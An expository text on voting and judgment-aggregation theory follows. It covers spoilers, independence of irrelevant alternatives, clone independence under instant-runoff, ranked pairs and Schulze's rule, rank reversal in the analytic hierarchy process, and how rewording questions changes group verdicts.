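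Simulations can supply complete rankings. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* reports on about 4,000 real elections and millions of synthetic ones, and finds that instant-runoff and rules that elect the majority winner are the least prone to spoilers. In the Milwaukee Independent, mathematicians from what appears to be the same project write that they simulated 60 million elections and that plurality produced a spoiler up to 15 times as often as instant-runoff. According to Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, the real political elections include 1,128 from Scotland, 567 from the United States and 327 from Australia. Scottish parties often run several candidates for several seats, so treating those elections as if they had one winner probably exaggerates vote-splitting under plurality.

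### The case for using third options

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives condition discards some information that may be useful. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln seem irrelevant to how Al Gore and George W. Bush should be ranked. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and a voter who ranked him between Gore and Bush arguably gave some information about how far apart that voter considered the two.

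*Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion* (Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose 51 per cent of voters rank x first, y second and a hundred other options below them, while the remaining 49 per cent rank y first and x last. The majority probably prefers x to y only slightly, and the minority probably prefers y to x by a lot. The Borda count picks y. Arrow's condition forbids any use of the hundred other options, so a majority vote between x and y decides, and x wins.

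*Pairwise distortion* measures how much total utility a rule loses when it chooses between two options. It is the total utility of the better option divided by that of the chosen option. If A is worth 110 units to the voters in total and B is worth 100, choosing A gives a distortion of 1 and choosing B gives 1.1.

They then drew thousands of random profiles of 30 voters and up to 15 options. Some used random utilities, some placed voters and options at random points on a plane, and others used real people's ratings of bars. Majority voting on the pair gave the same average distortion however many other options there were, since it ignores them. The Borda count and Copeland's rule, which scores each option by how many others it beats head to head, did better than majority voting and improved as options were added. Plurality did worse than majority voting and worsened as options were added,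 because each voter reveals only a favourite.

The gains were modest, because average losses were a few per cent at most under every rule, though gains were larger for the worst pair in each profile. But when voters and options lay at random along a single line, the Borda count did worse than majority voting. Whether third options help therefore depends on both the rule and how people's preferences arise. Copeland's results should interest a designer who wants few spoilers, because the rule elects the majority winner whenever there is one and still makes some use of the other comparisons.

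Many people seem to use this information without prompting. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, asked participants to choose on behalf of groups of five after seeing how each member ranked the options. The choices assigned work tasks or sent a donation to a Swiss political party, and participants knew that any choice might take effect for a real group. Few followed majorities. More than 60 per cent chose as if using a points system that favours compromise even more than the Borda count, with more points gained by moving an option out of someone's last place than by moving it into first. In the extreme version of such a system, an option that all five people rank second beats one that four rank first and one ranks last.

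Ambuehl and Bernheim also ran the deletion test in two forms. Participants' choices stayed consistent when a losing option was unavailable but still appeared in everyone's rankings, but often changed when it was removed from the rankings too. Participants probably used the option's place in the rankings to judge how strongly group members felt about the other options. Calling these participants inconsistent would require explaining why they should have ignored evidence about what the group members wanted.

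### When voters know how the count works

That experiment gave the choosers accurate rankings. In an election, voters supply the rankings themselves and may have reason to distort them. Borda reportedly said that his method was meant for honest men. In the five-voter example, if the two supporters of B sincerely rank B, A, C, the Borda count elects A by 8 points to 7. If they pretend to prefer C to A, B wins by 7 to 6. When a rule treats C's position as evidence of strong feeling, voters can fake that evidence by moving C.

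The political scientist Iain McLean concludes that voting rules ought to satisfy Arrow's condition, because rules that violate it are grossly open to manipulation. His argument is strong against the Borda count in a contested election but weaker as a general defence of the condition, since Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that some manipulation is unavoidable. If a rule always names one winner, allows any of three or more options to win and is not a dictatorship, then some voter in some profile can gain by voting insincerely. The practical question is how easily people can manipulate a rule and whether they would want to. A person combining several criteria has no reason to deceive themselves, so they can let a third option affect how they rank two others much more freely than a party primary can.

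### Weaker guards

A rule can keep part of the protection by first dropping every option outside the *Smith set*, the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside it head to head. No option outside the set can then be a spoiler. In Alaska the set contains only Begich, so he would have won with or without Palin. Options inside the set can still be spoilers. This method also forces the rule to elect any majority winner, so a designer who wants the compromise option to win in the 51-to-49 example cannot use it.

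*Split Cycle* proposes *immunity to spoilers*, a condition that applies even when majority preferences form a cycle. If A would win without B on the ballot, a majority prefers A to B, and B does not win when added, then A must still win. Instant-runoff voting violated this condition in Burlington's 2009 election, where the Democrat, Andy Montroll, lost only because the Republican, Kurt Wright, was running. Voters preferred Montroll to Wright by 4,597 to 3,668 on Calia and colleagues' count, and Wright did not win either.

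Split Cycle satisfies immunity to spoilers. It identifies the narrowest victory in each majority cycle, then discards all those victories. Any option with no remaining defeats is a winner. Suppose 7 voters rank A, B, C; 3 rank B, C, A; and 5 rank C, A, B. A beats B by 12 to 3, B beats C by 10 to 5, and C beats A by 8 to 7. Split Cycle discards C's victory over A and elects A.

The rule still fails the deletion test, because C beats A once we remove B. But immunity to spoilers does not protect C here, since two thirds of the voters prefer B to C. B's presence is a reason to reject C, even though B doesn't win. A drawback of the rule is that it may not pick a single winner. In the three-voter cycle, all the victories are equally narrow, so the rule discards them all and the result is a three-way tie.

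The economist Eric Maskin weakens Arrow's condition. As Sana and colleagues describe it, his version lets the group's ranking of A against B depend on how many options each voter places between them, as well as on which of the two each voter prefers. The Borda count satisfies this, because the gap in points between A and B on any ballot is one more than the number of options between them. Plurality voting violates it, because a voter who changes from A, B, C to C, A, B takes a vote away from A without changing the order of A and B or the number of options between them. Maskin's condition therefore rules out this form of vote-splitting while allowing some use of how strongly people feel, and he uses it to single out the Borda count. The condition does not stop voters from ranking a rival below options they dislike even more.

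Sana and colleagues propose to measure how badly a rule fails on a given profile. They strike out each option in turn, rerun the rule, and count how many swaps of neighbouring options separate the new ranking from the old one without that option. With *m* options, the score is

σ = 1 − (total swaps) / (*m* × (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2).

A score of 1 means that no deletion changes the order of the remaining options, and 0 means that every deletion reverses it. In the original five-voter profile, the Borda ranking is B, A, C. Deleting C swaps A and B, while deleting A or B doesn't change the order. That is one swap out of a possible three, so the score is about 0.67.

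A companion score measures respect for majorities. It is based on the pair of options for which the smallest share of voters, *s*, agrees with the group's ranking. The score is *s*/(1 − *s*) if *s* is below one half, and 1 otherwise. It is 0 only if the group's ranking reverses a unanimous preference. In terms of these scores, Arrow's theorem is that only a dictatorship scores 1 for deletion and above 0 for majorities on every profile.

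In the 2022 council election for Renfrewshire's Ward 2, all five rules that Sana and colleagues tested put the same candidate first, but their deletion scores ranged from 0.93 for the Borda count to 0.73 for the single transferable vote, with plurality at 0.80. Across 1,070 Scottish elections, the Borda count most often had the highest score. This is compatible with the finding that instant-runoff and majority-based rules have the fewest spoilers, because the deletion score counts a swap between the last two candidates as heavily as a change of winner, and the single transferable vote was not designed to rank losers. Sana and colleagues also give unranked candidates no points. Brubach and colleagues found Borda spoilers in 44 elections under that convention and in 165 under another. The deletion score is more useful to a designer who needs a full ranking, for instance to draw up a shortlist,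 and a count of spoilers is enough if only the winner matters.

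## Testing what happens when an option is duplicated or split

No rule that follows majorities and always names one winner can pass the deletion test on every profile. A narrower test covers only duplicates, and several usable rules pass it. This test matters most where somebody can easily list one option as two. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, by Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, gives the example of a robot that must cross a shallow stream. It can walk to a bridge, or put on rain boots and wade. If its designers list "left boot first" and "right boot first" as separate plans, the robot has three options instead of two, but the split gives it no reason to prefer the bridge.

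### Tideman's definition and test

In Tideman's definition, two or more options are *clones* if no voter ranks any other option between them or level with one of them. A set of clones cannot include every option on the ballot. Voters can disagree about the order of the clones, as they did about B and B2 in the brick example.

To run the test, we replace one option by several clones in the same place on every ballot, then count again. A rule is *independent of clones* if it meets two conditions:

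1. One of the clones wins if the original option won, and none of them wins if it lost.
2. Every other option wins or loses exactly as it did before.

The definition uses only rankings, so it can't establish that two options are alike. Zavist and Tideman (1989) explain in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* that if all voters see two candidates as holding the same position, nobody has a reason to rank a third between them. But two very different candidates may also end up side by side on every ballot by chance, especially when there are few voters.

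### Rules that punish duplicates and rules that reward them

Duplicating an option hurts it under plurality, as in the brick example, but can help it under the Borda count. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. B's supporters then add B2, which every voter ranks just below B, and B wins with 7 points to A's 6.

| | Without B2 | With B2 |
|---|---|---|
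| 3 voters | A, B | A, B, B2 |
| 2 voters | B, A | B, B2, A |
| Borda points | A 3, B 2 | A 6, B 7, B2 2 |

Adding B2 gives B an extra point on all five ballots but A an extra point on only three. More copies can overturn a much larger lead. If 90 of 100 voters prefer A to B, A starts 80 points ahead. Each copy of B reduces that lead by 10 points, so nine copies put B ahead.

Freeman and colleagues prove that every rule that awards points by place on the ballot fails the clone test, unless it gives every place the same points.

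Copeland's rule did well at using information from third options, but cloning a losing option can change which of the other options wins. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C; one ranks B, C, A; and two rank C, A, B. If a tie counts as half a win, C has 1.5 pairwise wins, A has 1 and B has 0.5, so C is elected. If three clones replace B, A beats all three and has 3 wins. C still beats A but only ties with each clone, so it has 2.5 wins and A is elected instead.

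A designer should also test with more than two clones. The *minimax* rule elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is the narrowest. It always passes with two clones, but Tideman gives an example with 27 voters where it fails with three. Clones W, X and Y each beat Z by 15 to 12. Among themselves, W beats X by 18 to 9, X beats Y by 20 to 7, and Y beats W by 16 to 11. Z has the narrowest worst defeat, so it wins despite losing to every other option. If W withdraws, X wins instead.

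Tideman considers such cases extremely improbable and suggests that most electorates might accept them in return for a simpler rule. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) cites simulations in which minimax agreed with Schulze's clone-independent rule almost 99 per cent of the time. This agreement is less reassuring if somebody can add clones on purpose.

### Why three rules pass

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, by Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, gives an example of how instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule handle the clones A1 and A2.

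| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A2, A1, B |

Plurality elects B with 4 votes, although A1 would have won with 5 if A2 had not stood.

**Instant-runoff voting.** A2 has the fewest first-place votes, so it drops out and its two ballots go to A1. The totals are now 5 for A1, 4 for B and 3 for C, as if A2 had never stood. C drops out next, and A1 beats B by 8 to 4.

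The same happens in every round, because an eliminated clone's ballots pass to another clone and the options that aren't clones keep their totals. Freeman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other points system passes the clone test when used to eliminate options one at a time.

Tideman designed the ranked pairs rule to pass the clone test and also elect any majority winner. It lists the head-to-head results from the largest majority to the smallest, then accepts each in turn unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, the rule first accepts B over C and A2 over A1, both by 9 to 3, and then A1 and A2 over B, both by 8 to 4. It rejects C's 7-to-5 victories over A1 and A2 because they would complete cycles. The final ranking is A2, A1, B, C.

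Clones have identical results against every outside option, so they stay together in the ranking. Suppose a ranking put some outside options between two clones. Consider the largest majority in any contest between those options and the clones. If it favours the clones, we can move the lower clone up beside the higher one. If it favours the outside option, we can move the higher clone down beside the lower one. Either move respects the largest majority and reverses only smaller ones, so the rule would not have chosen the original ranking. Since the clones stay together, replacing them with one option leaves the order of the other options unchanged.

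**Schulze's rule** also counts indirect victories. A *path* from one option to another is a chain of head-to-head victories, and it is only as strong as its weakest victory. One option defeats another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back. In the example, C beats A2 directly with 7 votes. But A2 beats B with 8 votes and B beats C with 9, so A2 has a path to C of strength 8. A2 therefore defeats C and wins overall.

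Contests between clones can't affect how clones compare with outside options. Suppose a path runs from an outside option to A1, then to A2, then to B. A1 does exactly as well against B as A2 does, so we can skip A2 without weakening the path. We can shorten paths that start or end at a clone in the same way, so the number of clones doesn't affect whether an outside option defeats them.

Schulze reports that, as of October 2026, more than 200 organisations with over 4 million members in total use his rule, including the software project Debian. The Spanish city of Silla adopted the rule for referendums.

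Ties can undo these protections. If A and B tie and we draw lots with equal chances, adding a clone of A that also ties raises the chance that A or its clone wins from a half to two thirds. Tideman avoids this by drawing a voter at random and electing the tied option that voter ranks highest.

Ranked pairs has a further problem when several majorities are the same size. Zavist and Tideman found an election with nine voters and seven candidates in which one candidate could win only if a clone of a different candidate stood. They solve this by using one voter's ranking to order equal majorities. This makes the rule fully independent of clones but gives that voter extra power.

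### Which of the clones should win

Independence of clones does not determine which clone wins. In the 12-voter example, instant-runoff voting elects A1 although nine voters prefer A2. If the clones are two drafts of a constitution, those nine voters may care a lot about the difference.

*Composition consistency* is a stricter condition that also covers this choice. We merge each group of clones into one option and run the rule, then run it again among the members of the winning group. The final winner must be the same option the rule picks from the full ballots. Instant-runoff voting fails this condition because the two-stage count elects A2, which is not the winner on the full ballots.

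Berker and colleagues show that Schulze's rule and Split Cycle fail too. In their example with 15 voters, eight prefer one clone to the other, but both rules declare the two tied. Ranked pairs passes if one fixed voter's ranking breaks ties between majorities. Declaring a tie among all the candidates who win when some voter's ranking breaks these ties would restore equality between voters and keep the rule independent of clones, but the rule would no longer be composition-consistent. Maximal lotteries, a random method that a later section describes, treat voters equally and are composition-consistent.

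Berker and colleagues also argue that composition consistency can make it obvious to candidates that they have no reason to withdraw. They assume that each candidate wants the winner to be as similar to them as possible, and measure the similarity of two candidates by the size of the smallest group of clones that contains both. Under any clone-independent rule, a candidate then never gains by withdrawing, whatever the other candidates do.

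A candidate may still fail to see this. Suppose A1 is deciding whether to stand under instant-runoff voting. If A1 stands and B withdraws, C wins. If A1 withdraws and everybody else stands, A2 wins, and A1 much prefers A2 to C. This comparison is misleading because B's choice also changes, but it might persuade a nervous candidate to withdraw.

The economist Shengwu Li calls an action *obviously dominant* if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative. Standing for election is obviously dominant if the votes are counted in stages and candidates decide late whether to stand. The groups of clones compete first, and A1 decides only after the group containing A1 and A2 has won. One of the two will then win whatever A1 does. Under a composition-consistent rule, the staged count elects the same candidate as a single count would. A party could appear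 on the ballot as one option and hold its primary after winning.

The argument depends on the staged count and assumes that candidates care only about similarity, so it doesn't cover a candidate who detests a rival in the same party. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) defines "obvious" differently, by whether the count can proceed in suitable rounds. Instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs meet this definition, but Schulze's rule does not.

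Berker and colleagues suggest that this lack of obviousness may help explain why American parties still hold primaries before instant-runoff elections. Alaska's 2022 special election suggests a simpler reason, which is that parties may understand the rule well and still have grounds to worry about running two candidates. The two Republicans, Palin and Begich, were not clones, because about 10 per cent of all voters ranked Peltola between them, and Begich would have won if Palin had not run.

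### Near-duplicates

One unusual ballot is enough to stop two options from being clones, which is a serious weakness in any procedure that merges clones before counting. Tideman considered and rejected this approach because a tiny change in the votes can determine whether options are merged. Berker and colleagues describe a more careful version that makes almost any rule composition-consistent, but it also changes nothing when there are no exact clones.

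Delemazure proposes two ways to measure how close a pair of options is to being clones. One is the share of voters who rank something between them. The other is the average number of options that voters place between them. The measures can disagree. Suppose nine of ten voters rank two options side by side, and the tenth puts 98 others between them. Only 10 per cent of voters separate the pair, but the average number of options between them is 9.8.

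In 1,070 Scottish council elections, Delemazure found no exact clones, even among candidates of the same party. On average, 24 per cent of voters separated the closest pair. Pairs separated by at most 20 per cent of voters almost always belonged to the same party. Exact clones were much more common in small groups. They appeared in 22 of 48 figure skating competitions and 943 of 2,581 discussion groups in which five people ranked four statements that an AI system had written to summarise their views. Duplicates are also easy to make among the AI outputs that people compare to train models (covered in a later section).

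Delemazure proves that if a rule follows the majority when only two options are left, it cannot guarantee that it handles near-clones, however close, even if it handles exact clones. Suppose 50 voters rank A, B, C; 50 rank C, B, A; and one ranks A, C, B. Then B and C are exact clones, and A and B are near-clones, since only one voter in 101 ranks C between them.

- If A wins and we remove A, its near-clone B should win. But C beats B by 51 to 50.
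- If B wins and we remove B, its clone C should win. But A beats C by 51 to 50.
- If C wins and we remove C, its clone B should win. But A beats B by 51 to 50.

Adding more voters to the two large groups makes A and B as close to clones as we like, and the contradiction remains.

This standard may be too strict, so Delemazure also tries a weaker one, which requires only that we can remove at least one of the two near-clones without changing whether the winner comes from the pair. With three options and no ties, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule always meet it, and instant-runoff voting does so if at most a third of voters separate the pair. Alaska's election fits this result, because removing Begich leaves Peltola the winner. With four or more options, all three rules can fail the weaker standard however close the pair is.

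Failures are less common in real data. The table shows how often each rule met the strict standard for pairs that at least one voter, but no more than 20 per cent of voters, separated.

| Data | Instant-runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda count | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish elections | 94% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| Discussion groups | 85% | 83% | 71% | 73% |
| Figure skating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

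Skating competitions usually had a clear winner, so they are of little use for comparing the rules. In the Scottish elections, instant-runoff voting met the strict standard for 76 per cent of all pairs, compared with 94 per cent of near-duplicate pairs. The protection therefore weakens gradually as options become less alike. The weaker standard is less useful for comparing rules, since even plurality met it for at least 90 per cent of all pairs in each dataset.

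### Copies in decisions with several criteria

The same dispute arose among researchers who help people choose between options using several criteria. In the *analytic hierarchy process*, developed by Thomas Saaty, the user judges how many times better one option is than another on each criterion. The original version converts these judgments into scores that add up to 1 for each criterion, then combines the scores using the criteria's weights.

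*The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) traces the debate to a 1983 paper by Valerie Belton and Tony Gear. Their example has three equally important criteria.

| | A | B | C | Total | Total with a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 20 |
| Criterion 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Criterion 3 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 27 |

We score each option by dividing its entries by their row totals and averaging the results. B comes first with 0.47, ahead of A with 0.45 and C with 0.08. When we add an exact copy of B, A comes first with 0.37, while B and its copy have 0.29 each. The copy almost doubles the total for criterion 1, where B is strong, so each point on that criterion counts for just over half as much as before. It barely changes the total for criterion 2, where A is strong.

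Belton and Gear proposed giving the best option on each criterion a score of 1 and scaling the others in proportion. B then beats A by 2.11 to 2.00, and adding a copy of an existing option does not change these scores. But a new option can change the result if it exceeds the highest value on a criterion. Suppose D has 18 on criterion 1 and 1 on each of the others. B's score falls to 1.61 and A's to 1.94, so A overtakes B even though D comes third.

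*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) attributes these reversals to changing the scaling without adjusting the weights to match. If the total for criterion 1 rises from 11 to 20, the weight of that criterion should rise in the same proportion, so that each point keeps its value. With this correction, adding a copy of B or adding D does not change the order of A and B.

Saaty replied that copies can matter. A buyer who wants a hat nobody else has may prefer one hat to another until she finds that the shop has many copies of the first. By Broome's standard, being the only person with a particular hat and being one of many are different outcomes, because someone can reasonably prefer one to the other.

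The hat example does not justify the reversal in Belton and Gear's case, where none of the criteria concerned rarity. Saaty himself writes in *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes* that adding an option should not change the order of independent options unless it changes the criteria and judgements. If the buyer cares about rarity, she can make it a criterion and decide how much it counts. The original formula instead makes an adjustment that depends on the other scores, and it would make the same adjustment for someone who wants a printer model that many other people own.

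A duplicate can also matter for other reasons. Copies may carry information, as when a shopper sees a market stall full of identical "antique" vases and realizes they are probably not antique. Copies also matter when the group will choose more than one option, since two identical flats can house two families. To find out whether a copy matters, a designer can ask people before the count whether knowing about it would change how they value the original. In the brick example, the voters would presumably say no.

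### Candidates who share only a name

Candidates with the same name pose the opposite problem, because they may look alike on the ballot but have nothing else in common. In India's 2014 general election, Chandu Lal Sahu of the Bharatiya Janata Party faced ten independents who shared his name. He beat Ajit Jogi of the Congress party by 1,217 votes, 503,514 to 502,297. If 122 more of his voters had mistakenly chosen each namesake, he would have lost.

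Namesakes are usually not clones, because a voter who knows the candidates may rank the one she supports first and an unknown namesake last, with everyone else in between. A voting rule that satisfies independence of clones may therefore still give a different result when a namesake runs. Instant-runoff voting also can't transfer a ballot from the namesake to the candidate she meant if a voter ranks only the namesake by mistake.

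A voter who mistakes a namesake for her preferred candidate casts the same ballot as someone who really supports the namesake, so no counting rule can reliably recover what she meant. The confusion has to be prevented before the vote, for example by printing each candidate's photograph and party beside the name.

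## Testing whether rewording the question changes the answer

Groups such as courts, tenure committees and parliaments often have to answer several logically connected yes-or-no questions, rather than choose from a list of options. *Judgment aggregation* is the study of how to combine people's answers to such questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the formal work on it grew out of a puzzle about courts that the legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in the 1980s.

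Suppose a defendant must pay damages only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One of three judges believes both. The second thinks the contract was valid but that he did not break it. The third thinks he did what the contract forbade but that the contract was invalid. A majority accepts each premise, but only the first judge would award damages.

Under *premise-based voting*, the court votes on the two premises and derives the conclusion, so the defendant pays. Under *conclusion-based voting*, the court votes only on the judges' individual verdicts, so he doesn't pay. This conflict is the *doctrinal paradox*. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, points out that voting on the conclusion respects the judges' final views, while voting on the premises gives the court a rationale.

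Accuracy doesn't always favour the same method either. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz model a committee that should grant tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. Suppose half of all candidates meet each standard, independently, and each member judges each standard correctly 60 per cent of the time. By their formulas, a committee of three reaches the right verdict 71 per cent of the time by voting on each standard (the premises) and 73 per cent by voting on tenure itself (the conclusion). With 101 members, the figures are 98 and 75 per cent. Small committees make more mistakes, and those mistakes more often happen to produce the right verdict when members vote on the conclusion. If the committee must also be right about both standards, voting on premises is always better.

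### Bonn and Berlin

Another problem with premise-based voting is that a group can often choose between several equivalent sets of premises. In 1991 the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, adapt this debate to an imaginary committee of three, which must choose one of the two cities for the parliament and one for the government. Member 1 wants to move both, member 2 only the parliament, and member 3 only the government.

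| | Move parliament? | Move government? | Move both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the first two questions, both institutions move. But it could equally well ask whether to move the parliament and whether to keep both institutions in one city. A member's answers to either pair of questions determine their answers to the other pair, and a member who wants to move both institutions still answers yes twice.

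| | Move parliament? | Keep both in one city? | Move both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

Now the parliament moves alone, although no member has changed their mind. The committee could also ask whether to move the government and whether to keep both institutions in one city. Members 1 and 3 would then outvote member 2 on moving the government, members 2 and 3 would vote to separate the institutions, and the government would move alone. Each pair of questions therefore produces the outcome a different member wanted. A direct vote on "move both" always fails, but it doesn't settle where either institution goes.

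### Translation invariance

A *complete position* is a set of answers to all the basic questions. With *k* basic questions there are 2ᵏ complete positions, so the committee has four. Rewording the questions only changes how we record these positions. For example, Member 3's plan is "no, yes" in the first table and "no, no" in the second. A *translation* gives each position a new record, and no two positions share one. It neither adds nor removes detail, unlike the finer descriptions of outcomes that the next section covers.

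A rule *f* satisfies *translation invariance* if, for every translation τ and every list of positions *v*₁ to *v*ₙ,

*f*(τ(*v*₁), …, τ(*v*ₙ)) = τ(*f*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ)).

The rule must give the same result whether we translate everyone's answers before applying it or translate its output afterward. This is neutrality applied to complete positions instead of candidates.

Cariani and colleagues give three reasons for wanting a rule whose result doesn't depend on how the question is worded. If the result does depend on the wording, the group must agree on the wording before it votes, and it may have no authority to decide this and no clear idea of what to argue about. Members can also manipulate the result by fighting for the wording that suits them. And in cases such as Bonn and Berlin, several wordings seem equally good. They regard the condition, like anonymity and neutrality, as usually but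 not always desirable.

To run the test, we translate the ballots into another set of basic questions, count again and compare the results. If we ignore the order of the questions and whether each is asked in the negative, two basic questions have only three equivalent sets, all of which appear above. Three basic questions have 840, so a designer will usually have to limit the test to wordings that somebody might seriously propose.

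### Which rules pass

Cariani and colleagues group voters into *sects*, each made up of all the voters who hold the same complete position. A rule is *sectarian* if it chooses a winning sect using only who agrees with whom, then adopts that sect's position. They prove that when *n* voters face at least log₂(*n* + 2) basic questions, a rule that always returns a complete position is translation invariant exactly when it is sectarian. This condition requires at least three questions for three voters and ten for 1,000.

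The proof has two main steps.

1. Suppose the rule adopts a position *w* that no voter holds. The bound guarantees at least *n* + 2 positions, so there is another position *x* that no voter holds. Take the translation that swaps *w* and *x*. It changes nobody's ballot, so the rule must still return *w*, but translation invariance requires *x*. The rule must therefore always adopt some voter's position.
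2. If the voters divide into the same sects in two profiles, some translation turns one profile into the other. The rule must then adopt the same voter's position in both.

Such a rule can't treat voters alike. Suppose three voters hold three different positions and the rule adopts voter 1's. If voters 1 and 2 swap ballots, no two voters share a position, just as before, so the rule must again adopt voter 1's. But voter 1 now holds voter 2's old position, so the swap changes the result, which anonymity forbids.

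The theorem does not apply to the Bonn and Berlin committee, which has one question too few. An invariant rule can treat the committee's three members alike, but only if it selects the plan to move neither institution. Because no member supports that plan, it is the only one that can be distinguished from the others without referring to wording or names.

A sectarian rule need not be a dictatorship. The most natural one adopts the most common complete position and breaks ties in favour of the voter who comes first on a fixed list. The first voter has extra power only in a tie, so Cariani and colleagues attribute the loss of anonymity to the need to break ties.

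They also prove that any invariant rule covered by the theorem is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation by voters. Suppose two voters want to move neither institution, two want to move both, and one wants to move only the parliament. If the tie-break favours moving neither, the fifth voter can get the parliament moved by claiming to want both. A group can therefore prevent disputes over wording and still face insincere voting.

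### Letting the group stay undecided

A rule without a tie-break can return every position that is tied for most common, and the group then accepts only what those positions share. This rule is translation invariant and anonymous. In the Bonn and Berlin example, it returns all three members' plans, so the committee agrees that at least one institution should move and leaves open which one.

This answer is honest, but the committee still has to choose a site for the parliament. Some groups cannot leave a question open, and they give up anonymity if they settle it with a casting vote, or neutrality if they settle it in favour of the status quo.

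The rule also shares a weakness with plurality voting, because it is plurality voting on complete positions. Although rewording can't change its result, adding an unrelated question can. Suppose 60 members want to move the parliament and 40 don't, and somebody adds a question about repainting the old chamber. The 40 all want it repainted, while the 60 split 31 to 29 in favour. The most common position is now to stay and repaint, with 40 supporters, so the parliament stays.

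*Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) proposes a condition that rules this out. If the questions fall into logically independent groups, the result must be the same whether we process each group separately or all of them together. Some known rules satisfy this condition. Cariani and colleagues similarly suggest applying the most-common-position rule separately to each set of related questions. This protects against rewording within each set, but someone must decide which questions are related.

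A third drawback is that the rule can't take near-agreement into account. In the first Bonn and Berlin table, a member who wants to move both institutions and one who wants to move neither give different answers to both basic questions. In the second, they differ on only one. Cariani and colleagues prove that the only measure of distance that stays the same under every translation treats any two different positions as equally far apart. Rules that select a compromise by minimising the total distance from everyone's answers therefore fail the test.

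Marquis and Schwind (2014), in *Lost in translation*, studied several restricted families of translations, or ways of rewording the question. They found that some otherwise rational methods for merging beliefs can give a different answer even under the most basic family.

### Are some questions more basic than others?

Philosophers of science met this problem earlier, when they tried to define what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Pavel Tichý that counts mistakes about basic facts. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake and "cold, dry and still" contains three. David Miller objected in 1974 that such counts depend on how we formulate the theories. We could instead choose as our basic facts whether it is hot, whether it is rainy exactly when it is hot,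 and whether it is windy exactly when it is hot. "Cold, dry and still" then contains one mistake, and "cold, rainy and windy" contains three.

One reply is that some properties are naturally more basic than others, and "hot" is a better candidate than "rainy exactly when hot". Cariani and colleagues see no reason to expect every group decision to have a privileged set of questions. They seem right about Bonn and Berlin, where keeping the two institutions together was itself a serious motion.

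The reply is stronger when something outside the vote fixes the questions. Under contract law, a court must ask about validity and breach, and a university's rules may name teaching and research. Members may also judge some questions better than others. Suppose each member of the tenure committee judges teaching correctly 60 per cent of the time, and research likewise, with independent errors. A member will then judge correctly whether a candidate meets both standards or neither, rather than just one, only 52 per cent of the time, because this requires getting both standards right (36 per cent) or both wrong (16 per cent). This is a good reason to ask about teaching and research separately.

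Premises often rest on further premises, so a group that agrees on them can still dispute which ones to vote on. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that voting at different levels can give different verdicts. Suppose good lecturing or good supervision is enough for teaching, and good articles or good books are enough for research. One of three committee members accepts only the candidate's lecturing and articles, another accepts only the supervision and books, and the third accepts nothing. All four questions fail by 2 to 1, so the candidate is rejected. If the committee votes on teaching and research instead, both pass by 2 to 1 and the candidate is accepted. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that it isn't always feasible to divide the questions into premises and conclusions.

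Another reply is that the rule should change with the language. For example, a committee could translate any set of questions into "move parliament" and "move government" before taking majorities, so that it gets the same result however the ballot is worded. But the choice of basic questions is then part of the rule, and a member who prefers a different pair can still object. Cariani and colleagues accept that such a rule could work if someone can justify its details, but think it would be very hard to put into practice.

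### Favourable and unfavourable wording

People also change their minds about which procedure is right. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) showed participants how seven experts had judged an employee. Participants read an argument for voting on each quality and an argument for voting on the compound claim, rated both arguments, and decided whether the claim was true.

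Every participant first saw the claim in favourable words, such as "competent and motivated". After two unrelated tasks, they saw the same pattern of yeses and noes with "incompetent" and "unmotivated". A second experiment, with different participants, replaced "and" with "or".

| Claim | Participants | Experts who said yes | Accepted the favourable claim | Accepted the unfavourable claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
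| Both qualities | 260 | 4 of 7 on each, 2 of 7 on both | 61% | 45% |
| At least one quality | 244 | 3 of 7 on each, 5 of 7 on at least one | 57% | 44% |

Participants tended to prefer whichever procedure helped the employee. Voting on each quality separately leads to accepting the claim when it uses "and", while voting on the compound claim does so when it uses "or". The average ratings changed only slightly, but enough to reverse the majority decision in both experiments. In the first experiment, separate voting's lead over compound voting fell from 0.34 points to −0.02, on a scale from −2 to 2.

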